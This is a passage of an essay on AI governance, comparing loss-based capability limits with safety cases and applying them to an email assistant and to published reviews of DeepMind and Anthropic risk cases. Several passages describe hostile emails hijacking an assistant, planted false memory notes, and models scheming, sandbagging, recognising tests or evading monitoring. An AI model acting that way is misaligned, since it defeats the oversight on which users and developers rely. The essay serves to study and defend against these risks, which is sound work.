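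Loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do, and is available before the later training that may make a model dangerous. Pachocki gave these reasons for using it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

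The most damaging drawback of loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from scores on its answers. Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as 机器之心 reports them, include scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale where higher is better.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
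| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The blogger TheZvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If the labs had agreed on such limits in 2023, they would have missed most of the progress that followed.

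Kaplan also objects that under a limit, developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing the last phase of the first training stage. They would give up almost nothing, since customers don't pay for a low loss. Developers could also stay under the limit by training a smaller model with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous because any flaw in the scoring teaches the model bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since the largest model was also the best at recognising tests. Kaplan also concedes that OpenAI has found models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

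The numbers also can't be compared between companies. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured loss on its own internal source code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Even on the same text, the result depends on how a model splits words. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, giving it the same overall probability and a total error of 10. If one splits the sentence into 10 fragments and the other into 20, their perplexities are 2.7 and 1.6. Companies could agree to divide by the number of characters instead, but they would also have to agree on a secret test text.

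Pachocki's proposal is more careful than a cap on loss alone, because by Kaplan's own summary the limits would rest on loss "and other measurements". Even an imperfect limit might slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability scores at the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as they did for the best such models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, which Ivanov doubts, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That might make a cap worth having, but perplexity would still not be a good way to rank products, because it would place o3 below GPT-4.5.

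Lawmakers have already had trouble with a single measure. California and New York define the most capable models partly by whether training used more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. In December 2026, an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some of the most capable.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures can conflict, so someone has to weigh them, and the appeal of a single number is lost. A certifier could still use any one of them to decide when to look more closely. A false alarm would then lead to an extra audit for the vendor, whereas a wrong grade could lose the vendor a sale or give buyers unwarranted confidence in the product.

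## Would a safety case do better than either scheme?

Under the TCSEC and the Common Criteria, evaluators check a product against a list of requirements. In a safety case, the developer instead argues that a system is safe enough for one stated use. A reviewer then tries to refute the argument and may question anything, including whether the developer looked for the right dangers. This approach is attractive for learned components because nobody knows what a complete list of requirements for them would contain.

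Safety cases come from British industries where accidents can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to nuclear power in 1965. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, regulations of 1992 required offshore operators to write safety cases, and railways adopted them too. The regulator sets a goal, often that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", and the operator chooses how to meet it and defends the choice. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson suggested that companies like this freedom for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that compliance was neither cheap nor easy and made operators take much more responsibility.

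### Claims, evidence and defeaters

To build a safety case, a developer starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer supports the smallest claims with evidence, such as a test result or a design review. In the argument, the developer explains why the evidence supports those claims and why they add up to the broad one.

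A defeater is a reason the argument could be wrong. It may contradict a claim, as an email that hijacks the assistant would, or it may weaken only the support for the claim, as evidence that the vendor trained the assistant on the test emails would. The developer has to either answer each defeater or admit that it remains and say who has accepted the risk.

Here is a short safety case for Property 2 (the assistant never obeys instructions in an incoming message). The assistant plans its steps before reading any mail, as CaMeL does. The top claim is that an ordinary accountancy firm can accept the risk of hostile email until the end of March, provided the model stays the same. The argument is that an email can do harm only through what the assistant does or what it tells the user.

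| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An email cannot add an action to the user's task | A review of the code that fixes the steps in advance | If the user says "deal with whatever the suppliers need", the steps depend on the mail | The assistant asks before each such step |
| 2. Known attacks rarely distort a summary | At most 5 successes in 1,050 trials for each family of attacks | The vendor may have trained the assistant on similar emails | The laboratory wrote fresh emails |
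| **3. New attacks will not work much better (weakest step)** | An expert searched for a month and found none that did | Attackers have more than a month and share what they find | None yet |
| 4. A distorted summary will not cause a serious loss | Staff confirm new payment details by phone | Busy staff skip the call | The firm audits a sample of payments |

Claim 3 is the weakest because a search that finds nothing gives no failure rate for attacks that nobody has tried. A pass under a protection profile would have the same gap, but the buyer might not notice it. In a safety case, the gap is written into the argument, and the vendor can try to make less of the argument depend on Claim 3. For example, ordinary code could display every message from the firm's bank in full, so that a hijacked summary couldn't hide a fraud warning.

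A reviewer should also challenge the division into actions and words. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, a hostile email could plant a false note that causes harm a week later, and none of the four claims covers that.

A vendor that rents its model would need some of this evidence from the supplier. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar problem for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. It concludes that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model itself, which the leading developers don't currently supply.

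### Safety cases for AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made safety cases a research programme in 2024. Its researchers have since written safety case templates. One is for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks. Another, from 2025, is for arguing that the developer's controls would contain a model even if it tried to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also lists a sketch based on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help people judge questions too hard to check directly.

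A developer mainly chooses between the first two templates, which Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls inability cases and control cases. An inability case is simpler, but it no longer holds once the model becomes capable, and the developer then has to argue from safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues sketch a control case for misuse. It assumes that the developer needs a month to notice a growing risk and respond, a figure they call arbitrary.

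*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds templates for systems whose answers nobody can mark right or wrong and for models that keep changing. It applies them to a government system that evaluates tenders, and links the safety case's claims to live measurements so that a reviewer can see when the evidence for a claim weakens.

Google DeepMind published a case about a real model in 2025. It claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The argument had two steps:

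1. To do such harm, a model would need to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans could, and would also need basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities, because it did poorly on tasks designed to test them.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that they first had trouble working out what it claimed. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the paper, and "internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment.

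The reviewers then disputed the first step of DeepMind's argument, which was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. They cited two accidents that involved no skilled concealment. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither case was sabotage, and Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Still, the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls and do damage on that scale, which is enough to put the first step in doubt.

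For the second step, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini lacked the two abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. Among other gaps, DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

An evaluator using a checklist could easily have missed the problem with the first step. They would have confirmed that DeepMind ran the required tests and that Gemini's scores were low enough. The premise that severe harm requires concealment is doubtful, but it would have been part of the threat definition, which evaluators take as given under the Common Criteria.

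Anthropic's risk reports are similar to safety cases. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR (2026) agreed with the same conclusion about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It was concerned that the model might have recognised some of the tests, which would make its good behaviour in them weaker evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

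Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases begin too late. Developers finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their case rests on design decisions made throughout development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, partly meets this objection by calling for structured safety documents before a company continues any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases. Starting earlier can add evidence about a learned component's training data and how its answers were scored, but it can't supply a designer's account of each part, which aircraft engineers have.

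### The Nimrod inquiry

The most serious objection is that people who write a safety case look for evidence that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004 and 2005. The consultants' fees came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, later told the nuclear industry that the case had missed obvious risks and that the military had developed a culture of "paper safety" (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

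The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to the inquiry's report, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The inquiry also criticised the use of consultants who might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. Common Criteria vendors did something similar when they had design documents written after the product was finished, so checklists don't protect against this failure.

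AI makes it easier to produce safety that exists only on paper. In their paper on understanding, Barrett and Bloomfield warn that a language model can write a safety case that reads well although nobody at the company understands it. They propose testing whether the person who approves a system can explain the argument, predict what would break it and revise it. They have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

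Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger. The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, according to Feakins and colleagues. Renaming them would probably have helped less than paying somebody to argue against each case. OpenAI's guidelines include a version of this. A member of another team writes a dissent report, the training team has to reply, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run, as the Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. But the dissenter and the reviewers still work for the company that wants to train the model.

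### Confidence, comparison and reviewers

It is hard to say how confident a safety case should make anyone, because reviewers seldom know whether its claims would fail independently or together. Suppose a case needs 20 claims to hold and a reviewer is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 hold is $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. If the claims can fail only together, through one shared flaw, the chance is 95%. If exactly one claim must be false but nobody knows which, the chance is zero.

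The strength of a single piece of evidence is also uncertain. A test result supports a claim if the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a model that can't conceal its actions fails a concealment test 95% of the time, and a model that can conceal them fails 10% of the time when it tries its best. A failure is 9.5 times as likely from the first model. But if the capable model has an even chance of failing on purpose, it fails 55% of the time, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. The even chance is a guess, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. For reasons like this, the reviewers of DeepMind's case reported their judgements in words rather than numbers.

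A Common Criteria certificate doesn't state a probability either, which weakens this objection. The evidence can also lose its value as models change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Safety cases are harder to compare than grades or profiles. Two vendors can define harm differently, argue for different claims and both have good cases, which leaves a hospital's procurement officer with two long documents and no ranking. Martino Lena (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of regulators in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Developers decide for themselves what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices without dictating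 them. Standard templates would also help, although Feakins and colleagues warn against turning arguments into fixed rules, since the method's main advantage is that the argument fits the system.

There are also few competent reviewers. A team that included specialists in safety engineering and machine learning spent four person-months on just the first round of criticism of one case. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI.

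Reviewers need access as well as skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help competitors, so the public could read METR's conclusions but couldn't check much of the reasoning.

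### A safety case inside a protection profile

A protection profile's rationale is already a small argument from threats to requirements, but it doesn't have to explain why passing the tests shows that a product will meet a requirement when an attacker tries something new. This gap hardly matters for a router's certificate log, but in the mail assistant's safety case the missing step is claim 3, the weakest claim.

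The Common Criteria let a community define its own assurance requirements, so a profile could demand the missing step from the vendor:

1. The profile fixes the top claim, the setting and the minimum tests, so every vendor argues for the same thing.
2. It lists defeaters that every vendor must answer, such as "the assistant recognises test emails" or "the supplier changes the model".
3. The vendor submits its case and identifies the weakest step.
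4. A reviewer checks the evidence and then spends a fixed time on a counter-case, an argument that the product does not meet the claim.
5. The certification report lists the defeaters that remain.

A buyer could then compare products on the same claim and tests, while each vendor could still use the argument that suited its design.

No one seems to have published a proposal to put a safety case inside a Common Criteria profile, but other industries require or encourage similar cases. The road vehicle standard ISO 21434 requires manufacturers to argue for their vehicles' cybersecurity, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025). The US Food and Drug Administration encourages such cases when it approves medical devices, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*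 (2024).

The counter-case would be the hardest part to fit into the Common Criteria, because under Part 4 evaluation activities should be repeatable, and two good reviewers would attack the same argument in different ways. A scheme could base the pass or fail verdict on the fixed tests and the listed defeaters, and publish the counter-case with the verdict for buyers who can use it. If a counter-case exposed a serious flaw, the community could add that flaw to the list of defeaters for the next product.

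The reviewer would also need a reason to try hard, so the national authority, rather than the vendor, would probably have to choose the reviewer and pay them from a common fund.
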